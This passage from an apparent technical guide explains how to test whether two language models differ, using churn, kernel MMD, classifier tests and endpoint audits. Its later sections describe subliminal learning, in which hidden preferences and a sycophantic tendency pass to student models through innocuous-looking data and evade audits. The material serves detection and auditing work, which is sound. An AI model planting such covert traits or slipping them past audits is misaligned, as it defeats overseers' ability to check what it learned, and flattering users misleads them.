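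Self-churn varies widely between tasks. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) found that 1.2% to 2.3% of marks changed when its researchers reran four models on reworded GSM8K problems. In *WatchPoint* (2026), a study of web-development agents, 113 of 980 tasks (11.5%) switched between passing and failing, again at temperature zero. *PHREEQC-MCQ-200* (2026), a test of agents that operate chemistry-simulation software, found that GPT-5.1 was inconsistent on 59% of 200 questions, getting them right in some of its four runs and wrong in others. Four runs give each question more chances to change than two do.

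Average scores can also hide this instability. *HEPToolBench 1.2* (2026) ran ten models five times each on 28 particle-physics tasks. Results varied across runs in 49 of the 280 model-task pairs, but the models' average scores barely changed.

An evaluator who wants to know how much churn reflects a real change can run each model twice. Suppose the reference model gets an item right with probability *p* and the candidate with probability *q*, and that the runs are independent. The expected churn on that item is p(1 − q) + q(1 − p) between the models, 2p(1 − p) for the reference against itself and 2q(1 − q) for the candidate against itself. Subtracting the average of the two self-churns gives

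excess churn = (p + q − 2pq) − (p + q − p² − q²) = (p − q)²

Excess churn is never negative, so averaging it over items can't cancel a gain on one against a loss on another. If both models get every item right half the time, the churn between them and each model's churn against itself will all be about 50%, so the excess will be zero.

In Kübler and colleagues' tests, a 4-bit version of Llama 3.1 8B had 12.6% churn against the original. If its self-churn is similar to the original's, rerun noise accounts for roughly 1 to 3 percentage points of that, and compression causes most of the rest. Compression probably also causes most of the churn in the older models in Singh's collection. For the newer ones, whose median churn was 4.8%, noise could account for half or more. Singh's comparisons don't include reruns of the original models, so there is no way to check.

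Random sampling makes the problem much worse. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, the original Llama 3.1 8B produced about 20% flips at a temperature of just 0.3, and the 4-bit version produced about the same at temperature zero. An evaluator who saw only the flip rate couldn't tell whether compression or random sampling had caused it.

Running each model once at temperature zero avoids most of this noise, but it can misjudge individual items. The answer may flip when compression lowers the probability of the right option only from 51% to 49%, yet stay the same when the probability falls from 95% to 55%. *Beyond the Mean* (Cacioli, 2026) compared Llama 3 with Llama 3.1 by sampling ten answers to each of 2,000 MMLU-Pro questions, and counted a change as reliable only if it was clearly larger than the sampling noise. Accuracy rose by 1.6 points, while 21% of items changed reliably. Single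 runs at temperature zero missed 42% of the reliable changes, and 25% of the changes they showed were not reliable. These numbers are provisional because the paper is another single-author preprint and gives two different totals for the reliably changed items, 426 and 591.

Kübler and colleagues conclude that evaluators should test for a loss of accuracy and not treat churn itself as evidence of harm. That makes sense if the new model only needs to be as accurate as the old one. It is less helpful for someone who has promised customers that their existing results won't change, because correcting one customer's answers doesn't help another customer whose answers became wrong.

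### Different scores from the same answers

Scores can also differ when the outputs are identical. Standard software for GSM8K offers two filters for finding the final number in a model's answer. Singh applied both to the same 1,000 answers from Qwen2.5-1.5B, and accuracy was 0.232 with the strict filter and 0.566 with the flexible one. The strict filter did not allow a dollar sign before the number, which the model often wrote. It rejected 617 answers, 336 of which another extraction program marked as correct.

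Churn doesn't protect against this, because it is calculated from the same marks. On a subset of 200 problems, switching to the strict filter changed 91 marks from right to wrong and none in the other direction, so churn was 45.5% even though the text was the same. Ten compressed versions of the same model averaged 28.7% churn against the original on those problems. Using the same filter for both models removes only part of the risk. If a candidate model starts adding dollar signs that the reference model leaves out, the strict filter will make it look much worse at maths. An evaluator can usually catch this by reading some of the items whose marks changed.

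## Tests that compare whole outputs

Churn requires an answer key, so it doesn't help an evaluator compare free text, such as two models' medical advice or their summaries of a report. She needs to compare the answers themselves, either by measuring how similar they are within each model and between the two models, or by training a classifier to guess which model wrote each answer. Either approach can detect differences she didn't think to look for, though neither detects all of them.

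### Maximum mean discrepancy by hand

Maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD, starts with a kernel, which is a rule for scoring how similar two outputs are. If two models have the same output distribution, an answer from one should be as similar, on average, to the other model's answers as to other answers from its own model. Gao and colleagues measure the departure from this as

MMD = (average similarity within the reference model) + (average similarity within the candidate) − 2 × (average similarity between the two)

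Other authors call this quantity the squared MMD.

Suppose the evaluator asks both models about a medicine that patients should take once a day, and gets three answers from each.

| Reference model | Candidate model |
|---|---|
| take one tablet daily | take one tablet hourly |
| take one pill daily | take one pill hourly |
| take one capsule daily | take one capsule hourly |

Her simplest kernel uses an automated check that passes any answer with the right number of tablets. The kernel scores a pair of answers 1 if both pass and 0 otherwise. All six answers pass, so all three averages are 1, and the MMD is 1 + 1 − 2 × 1 = 0. With this kernel, the true MMD is the squared gap between the two pass rates, so it can't detect any difference that the pass rates don't already show.

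An exact-match kernel gives a score of 1 to identical answers and 0 to all others. No two of these six answers are identical, so every average is 0, which makes the MMD 0 as well.

The Hamming kernel counts the positions at which two answers have the same word, here as a share of the four positions. Any two reference answers match at three positions and score 0.75, and so do any two candidate answers. Between the models, three of the nine pairs use the same noun and match at three positions, while the other six match at only two. The average is (3 × 0.75 + 6 × 0.5) / 9, or about 0.583, so

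MMD = 0.75 + 0.75 − 2 × 0.583 ≈ 0.33

Only the Hamming kernel detects the change from "daily" to "hourly", which could poison a patient. As in the first section, three answers from each model are too few for a significant result.

When there are several prompts, Gao and colleagues compare only answers to the same prompt, then average the results over prompts. The true MMD for a prompt is never negative, so opposite differences on two prompts can't cancel, as they can when an evaluator pools answers across prompts.

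### Universal kernels and small samples

The exact-match kernel failed because the sample was too small. Suppose each model chooses among its three answers with equal probability. Two answers from the same model match a third of the time, and answers from different models never match. The true MMD is therefore 1/3 + 1/3 − 0 = 2/3, and a larger sample would reveal it.

Statisticians call a kernel universal if its true MMD is zero only when the two distributions are identical. The exact-match kernel is universal, but it can't detect a difference until answers repeat. If a model had a million equally likely answers, an evaluator would need to sample about 1,200 answers for an even chance of seeing a repeat.

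The Hamming kernel isn't universal, because the MMD computed with it depends only on how often each word appears at each position. Suppose the reference model answers "red means stop" half the time and "green means go" the other half, while the candidate splits its answers equally between "red means go" and "green means stop". At every position, the two models use the same words equally often. The average similarity is 2/3 within each model and 2/3 between them, so the MMD is exactly zero and more data won't change it. The exact-match kernel would detect this difference after a few answers.

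Some newer audits ask questions with few possible answers, which avoids having to choose between these kernels. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) describes repeatedly asking an endpoint to pick a letter, a number or a colour, and comparing its choices with those of a trusted endpoint. *AgentProv* (2026) offers a model several software tools that do the same job, typically four to six, and records which one it calls. Answers repeat constantly in both designs, so an exact comparison works well. However, the auditor learns only about those choices, and has to assume that a substituted or altered model would make them differently.

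### Model Equality Testing

Gao and colleagues compared these kernels on real models. They asked each model to continue 25 short Wikipedia snippets in five languages for up to 50 tokens, and collected an average of 10 answers per prompt. They then altered the models by storing their numbers with 4, 8 or 16 bits instead of 32, or by adding a watermark, a slight bias in word choice that lets a provider recognise its own text. Across these changes, the Hamming test had a median power of 77.4%.

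The kernel made a large difference. The table gives the power to detect three changes to Llama 3 8B at that sample size.

| Change | Hamming | Edit distance | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watermark | 100% | 14% | 4% |
| 4-bit version | 93% | 15% | 5% |
| 8-bit version | 79% | 16% | 4% |

The edit-distance kernel counts the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one answer into another. It should handle an extra word at the start of an answer better than a comparison of fixed positions, where that word shifts all the later ones. In this version, the similarity score falls exponentially with the number of edits and is about 0.00005 at ten edits, so for most pairs of long answers the kernel behaves almost like exact match.

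Detection rates also vary widely between models. For Gemma 2 9B, the Hamming test detected the 4-bit version only 12% of the time and the 8-bit version 6% of the time, the same as its false positive rate. An evaluator who relied on the median of 77.4% would badly overestimate her chance of detecting a compressed Gemma.

The test was also weak at detecting 16-bit versions. Its power started low and rose slowly as the sample grew, while the other tests reached full power with enough answers. Apparently the Hamming kernel is barely sensitive to the differences between 16-bit and 32-bit versions.

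Replacing the whole model was much easier to detect. Models divide text into tokens differently, so this test had to compare characters, which reduces power. It still detected every swap between model families in every trial. Within the Llama family, power ranged from 53% to 100%, depending on the pair and on which model served as the reference. More data helped with the harder cases. With five times as many answers, the character test's power to detect an 8-bit Llama 3 8B rose from 30% to 96%.

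In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues audited 31 commercial endpoints for less than a dollar each. They compared each endpoint's answers with those from Meta's weights at 16-bit and 32-bit precision, and an endpoint failed only if its answers differed significantly from both. Amazon Bedrock and Perplexity accounted for eight of the 11 failures. On the Wikipedia task, Perplexity's version of Llama 3 8B was about as far from the original as GPT-3.5 Turbo, a different company's model.

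The 20 endpoints that passed could still have been running altered models. When the researchers put their own altered copies through the same audit, it caught the 4-bit versions every time. But it caught an 8-bit Llama 3.1 8B only 12% of the time and an 8-bit Llama 3 8B practically never. A provider that had quietly switched its smaller models to 8 bits would probably have passed. (Percy Liang, one of the three researchers, co-founded Together AI, whose endpoints all passed. The paper discloses this and states that no provider saw the results before publication.)

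Auditors with more access can use probabilities as well as sampled text. An auditor who can run the claimed model herself can calculate the probability it gives each answer from the API, as *API-TAIL* (2026) does. Some APIs also return the probabilities of the most likely next tokens. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) proposes monitoring these for a single token after a fixed short prompt, on the reasoning that fine-tuning or compression usually changes all of a model's weights and so should shift almost any probability a little.

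### Training a classifier to tell the models apart

With MMD, the evaluator has to choose the kernel in advance. A classifier two-sample test learns from the data which features to compare. Lopez-Paz and Oquab set out five steps:

1. Label the reference model's answers 0 and the candidate's answers 1, with equal numbers of each.
2. Shuffle them and split them into a training set and a test set.
3. Train a classifier on the training set to predict the label.
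4. Measure its accuracy on the test set.
5. Compute the probability of an accuracy at least this high from guessing alone.

If the two distributions are identical, the answers contain no information about which model produced them, so the classifier's accuracy on *n* held-out answers has a mean of 50% and a standard error of √(1/(4n)). Suppose the evaluator has 500 answers from each model, trains the classifier on 800 and holds out 200. The standard error is √(1/800), or about 3.5 percentage points. If the classifier gets 115 of the 200 right, its accuracy is 57.5%, about 2.1 standard errors above chance, and the p-value is about 0.02.

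The classifier's accuracy also gives a minimum for how far apart the models are. No classifier can do better than 50% plus half the total variation distance, so a true accuracy of 57.5% means the distance is at least 0.15. A classifier that fails to beat chance doesn't put an upper limit on the distance, because a better classifier might have succeeded.

Holding out more answers for testing leaves fewer for training the classifier. According to Lopez-Paz and Oquab's formula, a classifier with a true accuracy of 57.5% gives a power of about 69% with 200 held-out answers. Holding out 400 would raise the power to 91% if the classifier stayed as accurate. But only 600 answers would be left for training, and if accuracy fell to 55%, the power would be 64%, lower than with the original split.

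In one set of experiments, a small neural network detected the difference in topic between two sets of machine-learning papers, such as Bayesian methods and deep learning, in every trial of all five comparisons. An MMD test that compared all pairs of papers detected the difference in 88% to 100% of trials, depending on the topics. A faster version that skipped most pairs detected it in 24% to 97%.

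Accuracy ignores how confident the classifier is, so a prediction made with 51% confidence counts the same as one made with 99%. Cai, Goggin and Jiang (2019), in *Two-Sample Test Based on Classification Probability*, therefore used the estimated probabilities. In one simulation, they compared two 100-dimensional normal distributions with the same means and variances but different correlations, so comparing the mean and standard deviation of each feature would have revealed no difference. Their test had more power than either MMD or classification accuracy, although they had picked the best classifiers from several they tried.

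### How weak clues add up

Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, trained classifiers on text from popular chat models of 2024. They collected 11,000 answers from each of GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3, and held out 1,000 from each for testing. Their classifier identified the source of 97.1% of the held-out answers, while random guessing would have identified 20%.

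Matching the models on length and format made little difference. In a similar experiment with four smaller open models, accuracy fell only from 96.3% to 93.0% when the researchers asked for a single paragraph of at most 100 words, and to 91.4% when they asked for plain text without lists or bold type. Comparing the average length of these short answers might well have shown no difference. Models from one family were harder to tell apart. With four sizes of Qwen2.5, accuracy was 59.8%, compared with 25% for guessing.

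To find out what the classifier relied on, the researchers removed information from the five chat models' answers and trained new classifiers on what was left.

| Version of the answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original text | 97.1% |
| Without punctuation or formatting | 95.1% |
| Words in random order | 88.9% |
| Letters in random order | 39.1% |

So most of the information is in the choice of words. Even a simple classifier that used only the weighted frequencies of words and word pairs reached 85.5% accuracy. Its most useful clues included "certainly" and "such as" for ChatGPT and "based on" for Claude.

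The classifier's accuracy on shuffled letters was 39.1%, nearly twice the rate for guessing. With 5,000 held-out answers, that would be more than 30 standard errors above chance. Sun and colleagues describe the result as approaching chance, and the models' average letter frequencies do look almost identical on their chart. The classifier may have relied partly on answer length, which shuffling leaves unchanged.

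A classifier can combine many differences that are each too small to distinguish two models reliably. Suppose the average frequency of one word differs between the models by 0.2 standard deviations, measured across answers. Using that word alone, an ideal classifier can identify which model wrote an answer 54% of the time. With 100 such words that vary independently, the combined difference is √100 × 0.2 = 2 standard deviations, and accuracy rises to 84%. An evaluator who compared only a few words or averages could easily miss this difference.

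The same classifiers did poorly at recognising how an answer had been sampled from a single model. Sun and colleagues compared four common sampling methods for Llama 3.1 8B, and accuracy on each pair of methods was between 50.0% and 59.6%, where guessing would give 50%. In a separate experiment with five temperatures, accuracy was 37.9%, where guessing would give 20%. Yet Gao and colleagues' Hamming test distinguished a temperature of 1 from 0.5 or 1.5 in at least 97% of trials.

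The two studies used different temperatures, but their results probably differ mainly because the methods measure different things. A low temperature makes a model's answers to the same prompt more alike, which a classifier that reads one answer at a time can't detect, whereas the Hamming test compares many answers to the same prompt. Even low accuracy can be strong evidence of a difference. If 2,000 answers were held out, an accuracy of 59.6% would be more than eight standard errors above chance. Accuracy measures how easily someone could identify the source of one answer, while the p-value depends on how many answers the evaluator has.

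### Comparing meaning and naming the differences

A test based on exact words will treat a paraphrase as a difference. Rauba and colleagues give the example of "Targeted radiation therapy is suggested" and "We suggest targeted radiation therapy". The sentences mean the same thing but share no word in the same position, so their Hamming similarity is zero.

One test uses embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a language model assigns to texts so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. It computes the similarity between every pair of answers from the reference model, and between every pair made up of one answer from each model. It then measures how much these two sets of similarities differ. The test suits an evaluator who cares about the content of medical advice but not its phrasing. However, its results depend on the embedding. If "take one tablet daily" and "take one tablet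 hourly" have very similar embeddings, the test will have little power to detect a change from one to the other.

A test can also miss a difference if it leaves out how similar the candidate model's answers are to each other. Suppose the reference model chooses equally often among three quite different treatments, and the candidate always recommends the first. Two reference answers agree a third of the time, and so do a reference answer and a candidate answer. The two sets of similarities therefore have the same distribution, however many answers the evaluator collects. MMD also includes the similarity between candidate answers, which is 1 here, so with an exact-match kernel it comes to 1/3 + 1 − 2/3 = 2/3.

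None of these tests explains a difference in words, but an evaluator can ask a language model to do so. *VibeCheck* (Dunlap, Mandal and colleagues, 2024) had GPT-4o read small batches of paired answers and propose ways in which the two models differed, such as "formal" versus "friendly". Two other language models then judged which answer in each new pair ranked higher on each trait, and they judged every pair in both orders to guard against a preference for whichever answer came first. The system dropped traits on which the judges disagreed too much or which didn't separate the models, then looked for new traits in the pairs it had misclassified.

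On real conversations from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare models, the resulting traits predicted which model wrote which answer with 80% accuracy and which answer the user preferred with 61% accuracy. Llama 3 70B was funnier than GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus and more willing to give controversial answers, while the other two commented more on ethics and limitations. A list of differences like this is more useful to someone choosing a model than an MMD of 0.03.

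A system that describes the differences between two sets of outputs can also miss the most important ones. Dunlap and colleagues compared their system's findings with those of 200 people who had read answers by humans and by ChatGPT. The system found most of the same differences, but it missed that ChatGPT sometimes made up facts and that it stuck to the literal question while the human writers addressed what the asker might have meant. Unlike a difference in tone, a made-up fact is visible only to a reader who knows or checks the truth.

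The rule for dropping traits reintroduces the problem of pooling. For each pair, the system scores a trait as +1 or −1 depending on which model ranks higher, and it drops the trait if the average is close to zero. If one model is more cautious on medical questions and less cautious on legal ones, the scores could cancel out, and the system would drop caution from the list. The judges may also be unreliable, which a later section discusses.

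### Why no test detects everything

Each test so far is strong against some differences and weak against others, and this is unavoidable. Arnold Janssen proved in *Global Power Functions of Goodness of Fit Tests* (2000) that any test has good power against small differences only in a limited number of directions. In all other directions, its power is barely higher than its false positive rate. Janssen's theorem concerns tests of one sample against a known distribution, but two-sample tests have the same limit, even with universal kernels. Tests with these kernels can detect any particular difference with enough samples, but at any given sample size there are other differences they will almost certainly miss.

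The problem gets worse as the number of features grows. Aaditya Ramdas and colleagues showed in 2015 that kernel tests lose power in high dimensions when the size of the difference stays the same. Ramdas, Singh and Wasserman (2016), in *Classification Accuracy as a Proxy for Two Sample Testing*, give a formula for the best power that any test can guarantee in a simple case, where two bell curves with *d* features differ only in their means. For small differences and a significance level of 0.05, it is roughly

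power ≈ Φ(n × Ψ² / √(8d) − 1.645)

Here *n* is the number of answers from each model, Ψ is the size of the shift in standard deviations, and Φ(x) is the probability that a value drawn from a standard bell curve is below *x*. Suppose the evaluator has 4,000 answers from each model, and the models differ by half a standard deviation in one feature, but she doesn't know which one. With 10,000 features, the guaranteed power is about 97%. It falls to 30% with 100,000 features and 10% with a million. If she knew which feature would shift and in which direction, she would need 100 answers from each model to reach the same 97%.

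This is a strong reason to combine a general test with a few targeted statistics, such as the check for wrong dosages suggested earlier. Each targeted statistic is much better than the general test at detecting one specific failure, but the general test can detect some failures that nobody anticipated.

Classifier tests lose additional power. In the same simple case, formulas from Ramdas and colleagues show that a test based on the accuracy of a linear classifier trained on half the data needs more answers than the best possible test to reach the same power, by a constant factor of about 2.5. This doesn't settle which test is better for comparing language models, because real text doesn't follow a bell curve and a flexible classifier may find patterns that a fixed kernel would miss. A later section compares the tests on models with known changes.

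### Differences that nobody cares about

A sensitive test can also detect differences of no practical importance. With a million held-out answers, a classifier accuracy of 50.1% would be statistically significant, even though it is almost useless for telling which model wrote any one answer. Gao and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on 1,000 examples of code, in one pass at a low learning rate. Their test could then detect the change more than half the time from the model's continuations of Wikipedia articles, though the change might not matter to someone who uses the model to continue encyclopedia articles.

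In the audit of API providers, the test almost always flagged both Fireworks' and Groq's versions of Llama 3.1 8B on a set of 20 coding problems. Fireworks' version solved 68% of the problems on average, about the same as the 32-bit reference model at 67%, while Groq's solved 26%. A user would care far more about the change in Groq's version, but the p-values don't distinguish between the two. The audit accepted both the 32-bit and 16-bit references as faithful, although the 16-bit one solved only 39%.

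The size of the MMD is only moderately more informative than the p-value. Across pairs of endpoints and reference models, it explained about 39% of the variation in the accuracy gap on these problems, and it did not show which model was better. Gao and colleagues recommend reading the answers when the MMD is large.

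## Differences that readers and classifiers miss but training picks up

Human readers, language models and simple classifiers can all miss a difference that matters. The strongest known example is subliminal learning, which Alex Cloud and colleagues described in 2025 and published in *Nature* the following year. They showed that one language model can pass on a preference, such as for owls, to another through lists of numbers that never mention owls.

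### How the experiment works

The experiment trains a "student" model on the outputs of a "teacher", which is a common way to build smaller or cheaper models. Cloud and colleagues' code was the starting point for van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, who reran the experiment on freely available models. For a preference such as pandas, they followed these steps:

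1. Give a model a system prompt (standing instructions that come before the user's question) stating that it loves pandas and thinks about them all the time. This model is the teacher.
2. Ask the teacher to continue lists of numbers between 0 and 999, and collect 30,000 answers.
3. Discard any answer that contains anything but correctly formatted numbers, and keep 10,000 of the rest.
4. Fine-tune a fresh copy of the same model on these answers, without the panda prompt. This copy is the student.
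5. Fine-tune another copy, the control, on numbers that the model wrote without the panda prompt.
6. Ask both copies for their favourite animal, and compare how often each names the panda.

The student and the control differ only in the numbers they trained on. In one test with Qwen2.5-7B, the teacher's prompt expressed a love of Donald Trump. The student named Trump as its favourite politician in about 78% of answers, compared with about 0.06% for the control.

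Preferences for politicians transferred more strongly than preferences for animals, and one of the three models, Ministral 8B, showed almost no effect. Qwen students trained on numbers from elephant, dog and tiger teachers named those animals less often than the control did. Some of this variation may be luck, though luck is not a plausible explanation for a jump from 0.06% to 78%. For each preference, van der Weijden and colleagues trained five students on the same 10,000 answers, but *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) found that the random seed used to generate the numbers matters much more than the training seed.

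### Attempts to find the trait in the numbers

According to Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, Cloud and colleagues tried two ways to detect the trait from the data alone. They asked other language models to judge the numbers, and they put hundreds or thousands of examples into a model's prompt to see whether it could work out the trait. Neither method worked. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) report in *From Data to Behavior* that neither human annotators nor leading language models could reliably spot such risks in training data.

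Van der Weijden and colleagues trained a simple logistic regression classifier to distinguish the panda teacher's numbers from the control numbers. Its AUC was 0.53, meaning that it had a 53% chance of giving a randomly chosen list from the panda teacher a higher "panda" score than a randomly chosen control list. Guessing would give 50%. They concluded that the two sets are not meaningfully separable.

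That conclusion may be too strong. With *m* held-out lists of each kind, the standard error of the AUC for a classifier that guesses at random is about 1/√(6m). If *m* were 2,000, the standard error would be about 0.009, and an AUC of 0.53 would be more than three standard errors above chance. The classifier would then have detected a difference between the two sets, even if a small one.

### Why training picks up the difference

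The two sets of numbers must differ, even if no classifier can tell them apart. Training turns a dataset into a model, so if both sets came from the same distribution, students and controls would behave alike, apart from chance. A gap in their preferences that persists across freshly generated datasets therefore proves that the distributions differ. This is a two-sample test in which the student's stated preference is the statistic.

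The difference in each answer could be tiny. The total variation distance between two sets of *n* independent answers is at most *n* times the distance between single answers. If the gap of 78 percentage points held across fresh datasets, then

distance per answer ≥ 0.78 / 10,000 ≈ 0.00008

At that minimum, even a perfect classifier that read one answer at a time would be right only 50.004% of the time.

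Training can use weak evidence because it adds up the effects of many examples. Suppose that each example moves the student 0.05 units towards the trait on average, with a standard deviation of 1 unit. A single example moves the student in the right direction only 52% of the time. After 10,000 examples, the expected movement is 500 units, with a standard deviation of only about 100.

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift*, measured this process. For each answer *r*, they defined a preference gap:

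gap(r) = log P(r | biased prompt) − average of log P(r | neutral prompt)

Each answer's gap is averaged over several neutral prompts. Some answers have a negative gap, but the expected gap over the teacher's answers is an average of KL divergences, so it is positive whenever the biased prompt changes the numbers. An answer's gap only weakly predicted how far one training step on it would move the student towards the trait, with correlations of 0.05 to 0.27. Liu and colleagues also sorted the answers into ten groups by gap and trained a student on each group. After 200 steps, the correlation between a group's average gap and its student's movement was 0.77 to 0.85. The two sets of correlations aren't directly comparable, because averaging within groups removes noise that affects single answers, but training on many answers averages out noise in much the same way.

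Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) propose in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* that the student learns a steering vector, a fixed direction that changes a model's behaviour when added to its internal activations. They found that the teacher's prompt acts largely like such a vector, and that training shifts the student's activations in nearly the same direction. Undoing the student's shift along that direction removed more than half of the trait-aligned behaviour. This account may not hold for every model. Hadley and Gultepe trained steering vectors directly on numbers from prompted teachers, using Gemma 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, and the vectors did not reliably transfer the preference.

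The student picks up the teacher's traits mainly when the two share a base model. Cloud and colleagues proved that if both start from the same weights, then under suitable conditions a small training step on any of the teacher's outputs moves the student towards the teacher or leaves it no further away. Their attempts at transfer between different models mostly failed, which suggested that shared starting weights might be necessary, but Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found that they are not. They trained thousands of students of small models and counted how many preferred the target animal more strongly than every control did.

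| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights and order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Pythia and OLMo, two model families | 14% | 2.5 points |

Transfer between different models occurs but is usually weak. In Pythia, the strongest cases often came after long training that also damaged the student's general language ability.

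### Indistinguishable to whom?

Whether two sets of outputs are distinguishable depends on the observer's data, computing power and access. In an extreme case from cryptography, a generator stretches a secret 256-bit key into a million random-looking bits. It can produce at most 2^256 of the 2^1,000,000 possible strings, so the total variation distance between its output and real coin flips is almost 1. Nobody knows a practical way to tell the two apart without the key, but someone with the key can check immediately.

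An observer who has the model and guesses the right prompt can tell the number lists apart much more easily than that. In *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026) measured how well Qwen2.5-7B predicted its own numbers under different system prompts. The average loss, or negative log-probability, was 0.516 with the default prompt and 0.410 with the animal-loving prompt that had produced the numbers. The gap of 0.106 is the average evidence for the true prompt. Losses like these are usually per token, but even if this one covers a whole answer, 100 answers would typically favour the true prompt by a factor of e^10.6, or about 40,000.

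Detection also depends on the computation applied to the data. Fine-tuning on examples can give a model a trait that it can't name after reading thousands of similar examples in its prompt.

A classifier also needs the right features, and these vary between models. Tang and colleagues counted how often a biased teacher began its answers with each number. They then replaced every number in an unbiased model's answers with a random draw from those frequencies, which removed any pattern in the order. In Pythia-160M, students trained on these lists still showed 40% to 92% of the original transfer, so the frequencies alone contained much of the signal. In OLMo-1B, the share was only 5% to 36%. Earlier studies of larger chat models found that shuffling a teacher's numbers across its answers greatly reduced transfer. A classifier that only counts numbers could therefore work well on Pythia's lists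 but miss most of the signal in a chat model's lists.

A classifier that fails might therefore have lacked data, or features that capture the difference, or access to the model that wrote the text.

### Searching for the trait before training

Hu and colleagues based a search method called SALVE on the evidence from the losses. In theory, the prompt that produced the data predicts it better than any other prompt, so SALVE searches for the prompt with the lowest loss. It first adjusts a "soft prompt", a set of 128 vectors that take the place of words, to fit the data. It then has the same model put this soft prompt into words, building the text sentence by sentence and keeping the versions that predict the data best.

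On numbers generated by cat, dog, eagle and owl teachers, SALVE produced a prompt that named the right animal in 18 of 20 runs. An earlier method that also puts soft prompts into words did so in 7 of 20. Seven other search methods never named the animal, including one in which GPT-5.4-mini proposed prompts after seeing examples and scores. All the methods searched the same kind of data, so the failures came from the methods rather than a lack of signal.

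SALVE also identified the animal in data that had almost no effect on students, such as numbers from Llama 3 models. Hu and colleagues suspected that the standard training method was the reason for the weak effect. When they added 16 meaningless tokens to the student's system prompt, or trained only the vectors that represent its input tokens, the Llama students acquired the preference too, so an unchanged student doesn't prove that the data are clean.

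Detection methods also fail in different cases. Hadley and Gultepe compared a model's activations on biased and control numbers and found no trace of the animal. The gradients, which indicate how training would change the model, did correlate with the trait, but only when the researchers had created the teacher with a steering vector rather than a prompt. SALVE works well for prompted teachers but much less reliably for steered ones.

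Wang and colleagues tried to predict a student's behaviour without training it. They averaged the untrained model's activations over the training examples, then added a multiple of this average to its activations while it answered questions about its favourites. The table shows how often Qwen3-14B named each target.

| Target | Before training | Predicted | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panda | 13.4% | 25.8% | 30.0% |
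| United Kingdom | 5.4% | 13.0% | 11.2% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 22.0% | 98.4% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 83.0% | 3.4% |

A keyword search and GPT-4o both gave 0% throughout. The new method did better, but it badly underestimated the figure for Reagan and got the direction wrong for New York. Training on ordinary data also lowered the New York figure, to 0.8%, so that fall may have little to do with the hidden preference. Wang and colleagues also tried several multiples and kept the best result, which may make the method look better than it is.

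Madl (2026), in *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning*, tested a check of whether the student's first training step points in the direction the teacher's weights moved when the teacher acquired the trait. In a small network for recognising digits, the check predicted transfer almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.997. But for the traits tested in real language models, Madl could not validate any check made before training. In one of those tests, a tendency to agree with the user transferred at about 63% of its strength in the teacher, and four different audits did not detect it.

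An auditor who can afford to train some test students has another option. Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Defence Against the Dark Arts of Distillation*, had one teacher write data for ten tasks, including number lists, code and news summaries, and fine-tuned a copy of Qwen2.5-7B on each. Different tasks require different skills, but the teacher's preference should affect every copy in a similar way. They therefore looked for the change in weights that was most consistent across copies:

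trait direction ∝ S⁻¹ × (average change in weights)

*S* is the covariance matrix of the changes, so multiplying by its inverse gives less weight to whatever varies between tasks. For each task tested, they estimated the direction from the other nine copies. Removing it from the remaining copy suppressed the animal preference without harming performance on the task. When they exaggerated the adjustment, the model began to mention the animal in answers to unrelated questions, which revealed the trait to someone who didn't know what to look for. However, the method always returns a direction, even when there is no hidden trait, and they tested it on only one model.

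### Comparisons between unrelated models

In the subliminal learning experiments, the researchers deliberately gave the teacher a trait that anyone could have found by asking about its favourite animal. The difference was hard to see only because the teacher's answers contained nothing but numbers. The experiments therefore don't show that two models with similar outputs usually have hidden differences.

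Training a student on a model's output also doesn't give an evaluator a general test for comparing, say, a Llama model with a Gemini model. Sun and colleagues found that ordinary text from unrelated models is usually easy to tell apart, so she hardly needs a trained student to show that they differ. Number lists affect a student from another family only weakly. She would also have to know what to ask the student. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, Zhao and Zhong (2026) gave teachers one of 30 traits in a category, such as colours or cities, and measured how students' preferences changed for all 30. In 75% of cases, some other trait gained more than the teacher's own. For example, a teacher that preferred emerald could raise the student's preference for green more than for emerald.

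Richer text can carry a trait between model families. Hu and colleagues used a small OLMo model to select the 25,000 pairs of preferred and rejected answers in a public dataset that best matched a hidden prompt to flatter the user. Training on these pairs made all five models they tested more sycophantic, including four that weren't used for the selection.

The danger is greatest when the candidate is a modified copy of the reference model and a company plans to train more copies of the reference model on the candidate's outputs. A slight change in which numbers the candidate picks may not matter if people will only read the outputs. A company that plans to train on them should also train a small test student and a control, and question both about more than the traits it already suspects.

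## Sample size, noise and the smallest detectable difference

Even when a statistic captures the difference between two models, a small sample can miss it. Before collecting any outputs, an evaluator can calculate the smallest difference her comparison is likely to detect. If she then gets a null result, she will know which differences she had a good chance of seeing.

### Sample sizes for two rates

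Suppose the reference model refuses 10% of prompts, and the evaluator wants to find out whether the candidate refuses 12%. With *n* independent outputs from each model, the observed gap has a standard error of

SE = √((p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / n)

A two-sided test at the 5% level calls the gap significant if it is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. The observed gap varies around the true one, so to pass that threshold 80% of the time, the true gap must exceed it by another 0.84 standard errors. The minimum detectable difference is therefore 2.8 standard errors. Solving for *n* gives

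n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / (p₁ − p₂)²

n = 7.85 × (0.09 + 0.1056) / 0.0004 ≈ 3,840 outputs per model

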